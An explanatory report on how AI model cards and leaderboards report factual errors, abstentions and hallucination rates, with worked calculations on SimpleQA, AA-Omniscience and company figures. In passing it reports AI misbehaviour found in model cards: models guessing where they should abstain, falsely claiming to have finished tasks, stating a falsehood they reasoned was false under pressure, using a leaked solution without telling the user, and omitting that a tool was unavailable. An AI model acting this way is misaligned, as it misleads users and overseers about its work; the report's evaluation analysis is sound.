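# How single-number accuracy reporting hides errors and abstentions in AI model cards

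## What an accuracy figure counts and what it leaves out

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's tests, limits and safety results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record, citing as a precedent the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. The cards for today's large language models are usually far longer, and many are called "system cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one component of a wider system card, and lists Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as an equivalent, but in practice developers use "model card" and "system card" for the same kind of document.

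Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to have several kinds of readers. Developers compare their model with others and decide how to train the next one. Software teams design products around a model's known weaknesses, and organisations decide whether to adopt it. Policymakers want to know how a system may fail people, and a person harmed by one may use the card to seek a remedy. Nearly all of these readers need to know about a model's mistakes at least as much as about its successes. The template in the 2018 paper also has an entry for decision thresholds, the cut-offs that turn a model's output into one verdict or another. A language model has a similar threshold, the point at which it abstains instead of answering. Readers cannot tell where that point lies from an accuracy figure alone.

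### Three outcomes and the fractions built on them

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by giving no answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, because the addition contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. A response that tells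 the user to look the matter up online counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the grader on two.

Let C, W and A be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let N be their total, the number of questions asked. Every figure in the table below comes from those counts. The two models are OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and its older o4-mini.

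| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | W / N | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | A / N | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy when answering | C / (C + W) | 46% | 24% |
| Selective risk | W / (C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Net score | (C − W) / N, in points | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 33% | 99% |

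The top three rows are SimpleQA results that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes to the GPT-5 system card. The other rows are calculated from whole percentages, so they could be off by about a point.

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, which amounts to about 87 more correct answers over the whole benchmark. It also gave about 2,120 more wrong answers. When o4-mini answers a question of this kind, a user should expect it to be right about one time in four, compared with a little less than half the time for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so both net scores are below zero.

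o4-mini's error rate is almost three times the newer model's, but its selective risk (the share of its given answers that are wrong) is only 1.4 times as high. The newer model makes fewer errors mostly because it answers fewer questions. If o4-mini had abstained on about half of the questions at random, bringing its coverage down to 48%, its error rate would have dropped from 75% to about 36% and its accuracy from 24% to about 12%. The newer model has an error rate of 26% and an accuracy of 22%. This suggests that it abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong, although the table doesn't prove this because it compares two different models.

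The error rates on SimpleQA are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree on the answer. Faulty questions affect both models, so they do not erase the difference between them, but a two-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence when it is smaller than the benchmark's own fault rate. The 49-point gap in error rate is too large for faulty questions to explain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says it is still an open question whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones full of facts.

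### Why one number is not enough

The three shares in the top rows add up to 100%, so a reader who has any two can work out the third, but one share alone does not determine the other two.

An accuracy of 24% means that errors and abstentions together make up the other 76% of responses, but it doesn't show how they divide. The error rate could be anywhere from zero, if the model answers only what it gets right, to 76%, if it never abstains. The net score could therefore be anywhere from +24 to −52. o4-mini, which has this accuracy, scores almost at the bottom of that range, but a reader couldn't tell that from the accuracy figure alone.

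Another pair of models also had similar accuracy but very different error rates. In results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had an accuracy of 8.1% and an error rate of 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 8.6% and an error rate of 90.5%.

The range of possible error rates shrinks as accuracy rises, since the error rate can't exceed the share of questions the model did not get right. For the strongest current models, the range is narrower but still wide enough to matter. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of expert-level factual questions. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, as measured by accuracy. The leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% at its maximum setting,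 which by itself allows an error rate anywhere from 0 to 21%. The leaderboard also gives a net score of 67, and subtracting that from the accuracy puts the error rate at about 12%.

A single number that takes abstentions into account can still hide the error rate. Wei and colleagues discuss the F-score, which here is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering. In their example, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, and so does a model that gets only 19% of all questions right but is correct in 80% of the answers it gives. The first model's error rate is 70%, and the second's is about 5%.

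The net score has the same problem. It is zero for a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong, and also for a model that never answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 tested on its own index. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus have net scores of about −13.6 and −13.4, yet Opus answered four times as many questions correctly and made nearly twice as many errors. The net score also treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, a weighting that will suit some users and not others.

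A reader can recover the full split between correct answers, errors and abstentions from two numbers, such as accuracy and the error rate, accuracy and coverage, or accuracy and the net score. If the graders use a fourth category, the reader needs three numbers. Jackson and colleagues, for example, have a category for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8.

### What guessing does to accuracy

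Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's accuracy but never lower it, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. If it picks a date at random, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, it would average one correct answer and 364 false ones, which gives it a higher accuracy than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

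Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that post. They compare two hypothetical models that are alike except that one signals when it is uncertain and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on any test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. They argue that most prominent benchmarks score this way, that developers optimise their models for those benchmarks, and that this is why models still state falsehoods after training that was partly meant to stop them.

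The scoring result is arithmetic and needs no evidence. The explanation of how models came to behave as they do is a bigger claim, and the SimpleQA results for the two models are consistent with it but don't prove it. o4-mini answered 51 percentage points more of the questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its accuracy was only 2 points higher. If the two models had the same facts to draw on, about one in 25 of the extra answers was right, which looks a lot like guessing. But the models differ in more than how often they answer, so a proper test would change the scoring rule and keep the model the same.

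### Hallucinations and errors

People usually discuss false answers under the name "hallucination". In its narrow sense, the word means a confident false statement, which is roughly how OpenAI's post uses it. By that definition, an abstention is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong guess that the model presents as a guess.

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different things. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without any outside stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners that found its meaning drifting. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that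 researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

Some of the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination would remain even if everyone used the term carefully. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the model was supposed to follow the passage or real-world facts.

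People who disagree about the meaning of "hallucination" can still agree that o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions, because an error is a response that contradicts the test's answer key. This count is a little broader than the narrow definition of hallucination, since SimpleQA marks a hedged wrong answer as incorrect, while Kim and colleagues would classify it as expressed uncertainty. Anyone can check this difference against the grading rules.

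"Hallucination rate" is harder to check, because publishers use the name for different fractions. In OpenAI's post it means the error rate, wrong answers divided by all questions, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which gives 33% and 99% for the same results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains its hallucination rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated" and does not specify the denominator.

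Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as a share of the questions that a model did not get right. Even a specialist publication, DeepLearning.AI, misstates this in its article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

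## Reading the factuality figures that AI companies publish

Before comparing two companies' factuality figures, a reader has to find out more than the denominator. Companies also choose which questions to ask, whether the models may search the web, and who marks the answers, and they don't always explain these choices next to the result.

The table below compares figures from three companies. Anthropic's figures come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Google column contains only the accuracy figure Google gave when it announced Gemini 3 Pro. That figure is for a benchmark that Haas, Yona and colleagues introduced in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

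| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 18 November 2025 |
| Test | AA-Omniscience, public questions | ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors | SimpleQA Verified |
| Accuracy | Chart only | No | 72.1% |
| Error rate | Chart only | Chart only, as a share of responses | No |
| Abstention rate | Chart only | No | No |
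| Other figure in the text | Net score of 0.57 | None | None |
| Error bars | Yes | None mentioned in the text | No |
| Web search | Off | Not stated | Off |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated | AI model |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their model cards two days apart, but a buyer could not use them to compare the models on factual errors. The companies used different tests and reported different fractions, and OpenAI's text doesn't include a number for its result.

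Every entry needs a date because models and cards both change quickly. Anthropic released the successors to its two models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card again has a section on honesty, which Mowshowitz covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, but no separate one for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% is more than a year old and describes a model that Google has since replaced.

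Developers also revise cards after publishing them. On 22 September, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists corrections dated one day after publication. Anyone who copies a figure from a card should note which version it came from.

A card may also have been written mainly for a purpose other than reporting factuality. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists malicious use and loss of control as the company's two main categories of risk, and a wrong date in an answer to a history question doesn't fit naturally under either. Someone looking for a developer's factuality figures may have to check launch announcements and benchmark papers as well as the card.

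### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public portion of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions that Jackson and colleagues wrote from academic and industry sources. The model had no web search or documents to consult. Its net score was 0.57, equivalent to 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, which runs from −100 to 100.

A model could get that score by answering 57% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic helps readers distinguish such cases with a second chart, which shows each model's shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The text doesn't give figures for the individual bars, so readers have to estimate from the chart how often each model is right when it answers.

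The three-way split is most useful for comparing Mythos 5.1 with the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. If Anthropic had published only accuracy, Mythos 5.1 would have looked like an improvement, and readers would not have known that it also made more errors.

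The net score also gives a rough idea of how good the additional answers were. If Mythos 5.1 answered ten more questions in every hundred than Mythos 5 did, an unchanged net score would mean five more correct answers and five more wrong ones. A slightly lower net score means that wrong answers rose slightly more than correct ones, so on balance about half of the additional answers were right. Some users would accept those odds, but someone looking up a drug dose would probably prefer that the model abstain.

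The card is more than 200 pages long, but Anthropic includes this finding in its executive summary, so a buyer who reads only the opening pages will still learn that the model makes more errors.

A model can have a high net score and still guess when it should decline. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score, but only 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which measures how often a model declines when it doesn't have the right answer. Fable 5's net score was high because it answered so many questions correctly, even though it guessed more readily than many weaker models when it didn't have the right answer.

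#### Other kinds of hallucination in the same card

The Mythos 5.1 card also says that the model "hallucinates less than previously released models". This claim comes from a different test than the finding that the model gives more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, so the two don't necessarily contradict each other.

The claim about hallucinating less comes from an automated audit, in which other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 investigations and scored its behaviour. Among other things, they looked for false claims to have finished a task and for "input hallucination", which means misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. Mythos 5.1 did both less often than earlier models. Input hallucination matters most to a lawyer who asks the model to summarise a contract, but the AA-Omniscience result matters more if the lawyer asks it to recall when a statute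 came into force.

A third test in the card, MASK, had a less favourable result. It measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or an operator's instructions push it to. On the test's 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, it was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. A test of factual knowledge would miss this, because the model would give the right answer if asked plainly.

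A buyer therefore can't rely on one statement about "hallucination" or "honesty", even in a careful model card. It is more useful to check which situation the developer tested and whether it resembles the buyer's own.

The card handles denominators well in a test where the solution to a coding task had been left somewhere the model could find it. Anthropic measured how often models used the solution without telling the user, and showed this as a share of all tasks in one chart and as a share of the tasks where the model found the solution in another. Publishing both lets a reader distinguish models that rarely find the solution from models that disclose it. However, the accompanying text gives Mythos 5.1's rate as 70.1% without specifying which chart that number belongs to.

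Anthropic ran its factuality tests on Mythos 5.1, while most customers use Fable 5.1. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards. When one of them is triggered, an older model can take over the conversation. This should make little difference for ordinary questions, but a customer who asks about biology or cybersecurity may get answers from a model with a different error rate.

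#### What the April card added

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 card, has published figures for two of the three outcomes. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a question set called 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If all its other responses were wrong, its error rate was 27%, its net score (correct minus wrong) was about 33 points, and it was right on about 69% of the questions it attempted. A reader cannot calculate these figures for Mythos 5.1, because only one number is printed for it.

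### Google's accuracy figure

When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, it reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA. The original had some wrong answers in its key and too many questions on certain subjects, so the researchers removed duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers against sources. They also improved the instructions for the AI model that grades the responses. These changes make the accuracy figure more trustworthy than one from the original benchmark. But the figure still doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro answered all, some or none of the other 27.9% of questions wrongly, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

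Results from another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong much more often than it abstained. It gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right. If it behaved the same way on SimpleQA Verified, its error rate there would have been about 25%. This is only a rough guess because the two benchmarks have different questions. Google could replace it with a measured figure without further grading, because the grader already has to sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted to calculate accuracy.

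Google's own researchers, Haas and colleagues, instead use the F1 score as their headline measure, which is another name for the F-score described earlier. They report a score of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which by itself is compatible with any error rate from zero to 44.4%.

F1 is much more useful alongside accuracy, because a reader can then calculate coverage, the share of questions the model answered. Coverage equals twice the accuracy divided by F1, minus one. For example, a model with an F1 of 55.6 and an accuracy of 50% must have answered about 80% of the questions and got about 30% wrong. If a company's announcement gives the accuracy and a benchmark's leaderboard gives the F1 for the same test run, a reader can combine them to work out the shares of questions the model got wrong and left unanswered.

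The format of Google's model card may partly explain why it omits error rates. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the card's results table, which compares four models across many benchmarks and mostly gives each model one score per benchmark. That layout suits a mathematics competition, where a blank answer is usually as useless as a wrong one, but it suits factual questions less well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.7%, but the table doesn't show how often either model abstained. One of the mathematics tests has a second line of scores, so the format could also include an error rate.

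SimpleQA Verified also shows why error bars matter. Hugobowne's summary gives Claude Mythos Preview an accuracy of 70.2% on the benchmark, 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the difference could easily be chance. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, because some questions are hard for every model and others easy, but companies rarely publish per-question results.

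### How OpenAI's measure changed

OpenAI used three different approaches to measuring factual errors in a little over a year.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Short SimpleQA questions | Accuracy and error rate, as shares of all questions |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims as a share of all claims, and responses with an error as a share of all responses |
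| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Conversations that users flagged for errors | Responses with any error, and responses that repeat the flagged error |

There were good reasons to move from SimpleQA to real conversations, which are a better guide to what users will experience. People seldom ask ChatGPT only for the winner of an obscure award. They ask for explanations, plans and advice, and one answer may contain dozens of factual claims. SimpleQA also ignores useful caution, since its grader would treat "I think it was 1987, but check this" the same as a confident "1987".

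After the change, readers could no longer work out the abstention rate, which they could get from the GPT-5 card by subtraction. OpenAI also has no single measure that runs from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 26% on SimpleQA, and GPT-5.2 reportedly made an error in 5.8% of its responses. These figures can't be compared to measure progress, because the SimpleQA questions were chosen to be difficult and the later prompts were meant to be typical.

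The choice of comparison matters too, even when the test stays the same. AIgazine reports results for three models from the GPT-5.2 card, in which an AI grader with web access checked the answers:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

AIgazine summarises this as a fall in hallucinations of "roughly 30 to 40 percent". That fits the 34% fall in faulty responses since GPT-5.1, but wrong claims fell by more, 47%. GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5 on both measures, though, and compared with GPT-5, wrong claims fell by only 27% and faulty responses by 21%. When a company compares a new model only with the one just before it, the improvement looks larger if that earlier model was worse than its own predecessor.

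OpenAI claimed at launch that GPT-5.2's responses contained errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1's, according to AiNews. A buyer can't work out from a relative figure like this how many errors to expect. Drops from 10% to 7% and from 1% to 0.7% are both 30% reductions, but a company checking a thousand answers a day would have 70 faulty ones in the first case and 7 in the second.

#### Testing on conversations that users flagged

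To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and had Astra respond to them. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI found that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at the settings where the model reasons little before answering.

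An advantage of this approach is that the conversations contain mistakes that mattered enough for someone to report, which are hard to reproduce with trivia questions. OpenAI says it expects the error rates to be much higher than in normal use, because it deliberately picked cases where models tend to fail.

The comparison with older models is harder to interpret. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. If a developer collects the prompts on which the older model failed and tests both models on them, the older model may fail on nearly all of them again, while the newer one will fail on about 10%. The newer model will look ten times better even though the two are equally reliable. The effect would be much smaller if the older model's mistakes were random and it usually got the same prompt right on a second attempt.

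The effect of this on the Astra result depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says only that they came from its "prior models". The measure of repeated errors is the most susceptible, because the model that made a particular mistake is the most likely to make it again. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the same card's tests of resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI explains that it expected older models to do badly because the prompts had been designed to defeat them.

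Flagged conversations also contain only the errors that users noticed. A plausible false statement that nobody checks will never reach the test set, and such errors may do the most harm. Some flags will also be mistaken, because the model was right and the user was wrong.

OpenAI's chart also lacks an abstention figure. A response that declines to answer contains no factual error, so it counts as a success on both of OpenAI's measures. A model could reach an error rate of zero by declining to answer in every flagged conversation. Nobody would release such a model, but a smaller increase in declined answers is plausible, and it would appear in the chart as better factuality. Readers can't tell from the chart how much of Astra's improvement came from more accurate answers and how much, if any, came from answering less often.

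Abstentions are harder to count in a conversation than in a quiz, because a response may answer three parts of a request, decline a fourth and hedge on a fifth. OpenAI could still count the responses that leave the main question unanswered and publish their share beside the error rate.

### Error rates for long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so graders usually break it into separate factual claims and check each one. Developers then report one or both of these fractions:

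- The claim-level error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of claims checked.
- The response-level error rate is the number of responses with at least one wrong claim divided by the number of responses.

For GPT-5.2, these were 0.8% and 5.8%. The 5.8% matters more to a user who reads a whole answer and acts on it, since one wrong claim may be enough to cause trouble. Someone who uses a model to fill a database with individual facts would find the 0.8% more relevant.

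The gap between the two numbers depends mostly on how many claims a response contains. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, then a response with *n* claims has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At GPT-5.2's claim-level rate, this works out as follows:

| Claims in the response | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
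| 3 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 11.4% |
| 30 | 21.4% |

In practice, errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every claim in a biography wrong, which counts as many wrong claims but only one faulty response. So for a given pair of error rates, responses can contain more claims than the formula suggests. The average number of claims per response must be at least 5.8 divided by 0.8, or about seven, because every faulty response has at least one wrong claim. This minimum assumes that both rates count the same errors, which is uncertain because AIgazine describes the response-level figure as covering only major ones.

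The two rates can also change by different amounts. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the claim-level rate fell by 47% but the response-level rate fell by only 34%. GPT-5.2 may have put more claims into each response, or its errors may have been less clustered in the same responses. Publishing the average number of claims per response would help readers tell which.

#### Why saying less improves the figures

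A model can lower its response-level error rate by giving shorter answers, even with no gain in knowledge. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, cutting the typical response from 14 claims to 7 would reduce the share of responses containing an error from 10.6% to 5.5%. The claim-level error rate would stay the same if the model cut claims at random, but it would also fall if the model cut its lowest-confidence claims.

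The claim-level rate has its own weakness, because a model can also lower it by saying more. If one of an answer's ten claims is wrong, the error rate is 10%. Adding ten facts the user already knows lowers the rate to 5%, but the wrong claim remains and the answer is more tedious to read.

Sometimes a user would want a model to leave out a doubtful claim. Leaving it out is a kind of abstention, but it's less visible than "I don't know" because the reader may not realise that anything is missing. Suppose a patient asks how to use a new medicine safely, and a pharmacist would want the answer to cover ten points. One model covers nine of them correctly and gets the tenth wrong. Another covers two correctly and stops. The shorter answer has an error rate of zero at both levels, but it leaves out eight points the patient needed to know.

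An error rate for long answers needs a measure of completeness beside it. Experts can list the points a good answer should contain before testing begins, and graders can then count how many the model included. Researchers call the share of claims that are right "precision" and the share of required points that the answer covers "recall". A model that says less will usually gain precision and lose recall, and a report with both numbers lets readers see this trade-off.

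OpenAI already corrects for the opposite problem in its health tests. HealthBench scores a response against a list of criteria, and a longer response has more chances to meet them. On the main HealthBench test, OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below.

This adjustment changes which model scores higher. Before it, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with responses averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with responses averaging 1,760. After it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and Astra scored 58.3. OpenAI prints the adjusted score, the original score and the average length together, so readers who disagree with the size of the penalty can apply their own. In the same card's text on hallucinations, OpenAI reports neither response lengths nor a measure of completeness, even though shorter responses could lower the error rates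 there.

A length adjustment is a crude substitute for measuring completeness, because it deducts as many points for 500 characters of necessary warnings as for 500 characters of padding. But it takes little work, and any developer could add average length to a factuality result.

Some failures in long answers won't appear in either an error rate or a completeness score. Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In passages from the model card that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says the model cited papers with only "shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its ideas were. It took specialists to see that the evidence did not support the point. A grader that checks one claim at a time would probably have passed the answer, because every paper might exist and every statement about it might be true.

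### Who checks the claims

Once error rates fall below 1%, the grader's mistakes become a large part of the result. Wei and colleagues disagreed with SimpleQA's AI grader on about 0.7% of the responses they checked, even though the grader was given the correct answer. That is small next to error rates of 26% and 75%, but about the same size as GPT-5.2's claim-level error rate of 0.8%.

Open conversations have no answer key, so a grader has to look up each claim. Suppose 0.8% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches all of these but also marks 0.5% of the true claims as false. The reported error rate would be about 1.3%, and more than a third of the reported errors would actually be true claims. If the grader instead missed half of the false claims and marked no true claims as false, the reported rate would be 0.4%.

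A constant grading error distorts a comparison between two models less than it distorts the absolute figures. But the error may vary, because a grader could be more lenient towards a particular writing style or towards a model that shares its misconceptions. Developers should therefore name the grader and report how often people agreed with it on a sample from the same test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names the grader beside the September results.

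### What search does to the error rate

A factuality figure can come from a test where the model works from memory, often called "closed-book", or from one where it can look things up. Anthropic says its AA-Omniscience test was closed-book. For the flagged conversations, OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra could search.

Closed-book results can seem irrelevant to companies whose products search the web. If ChatGPT can look up who won an award in 2010, it may not matter much whether the underlying model can answer without searching. Tests with search switched on are closer to what users of these products get, and error rates on them are usually lower.

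But many developers who build on these models leave search off, because it adds cost and delay or because their data is private. Search can also find nothing useful, and then the model's behavior when working from memory matters again.

A made-up example shows how search can hide those habits. Two models each get half of a set of questions right from memory. When they don't know an answer, one usually guesses and the other usually abstains. With search, both models find the right answer to nine questions in ten, and on the rest they behave as they did before.

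| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model, from memory | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Cautious model, from memory | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Guessing model, with search | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Cautious model, with search | 95% | 1% | 4% |

With search, both models have an accuracy of 95%, and the difference between their error rates falls from 30 points to 3. The guessing model still makes four times as many errors, or 40,000 false answers per million questions compared with 10,000.

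The example probably overstates the benefit of search. Questions that search can't answer are likely to be obscure, so models will tend to do worse on them from memory too. Search also introduces new kinds of error, such as trusting an unreliable page or misreading a good one. Anthropic's measure of input hallucination is relevant here because a model can find the right source and still misreport what it contains.

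Comparing models with low error rates also requires larger tests. If the guessing model made 4 errors on 100 questions and the cautious model made 1, the gap could easily be luck. If they made 40 and 10 errors on 1,000 questions, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. A developer who switches search on and keeps the same small test set may be unable to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often a model's final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives this ratio in the text but leaves the rates to a chart, so the text alone doesn't show whether Astra's failures are rare or only less common than Sol's. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers were right.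 A model could report that it had no search tool and then guess anyway, or it could omit this and answer correctly from memory.

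## Reading benchmark and leaderboard scores

On independent leaderboards, a single tester gives every model the same questions, which removes one of the problems with company cards. But readers still need to know how the test scores wrong answers and "I don't know". Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give zero points for either.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstentions. They drew the benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, which they examined in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single benchmark of their own. Three benchmarks appear on both combined leaderboards, so there are ten distinct benchmarks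 in all.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice academic questions | None |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice graduate-level science | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | None in practice |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replying to real user chats | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks with exact or multiple-choice answers | None |
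| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | None |

WildBench probably favours guessing. An AI grader scores each reply from 1 to 10, under instructions to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

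Guessing can add several points to a score. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will average 64%.

Anyone can check the grading rules in the table, but choosing the benchmarks took some judgement. Three of the four researchers work or used to work for OpenAI, and four leaderboards are a small sample. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM's wider collection also includes BBQ, a test of social bias where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The lack of credit for "I don't know" matters less for some of these tasks than for others. A programmer can run a proposed software fix to see if it works, but someone who asks a model when an event happened usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

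At least one major leaderboard now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to avoiding wrong answers on the same test.

### How four factuality tests score a response

#### SimpleQA

SimpleQA's three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) are enough to calculate every measure in this report's first table. The SimpleQA paper suggests combining them into one number, either an F-score or an average score that deducts points for wrong answers, but many developers quote only accuracy.

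Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026 and published their accuracy and net scores. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its error rate, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate | Abstention rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 43 | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 5 | 44% | 7% | 53% |
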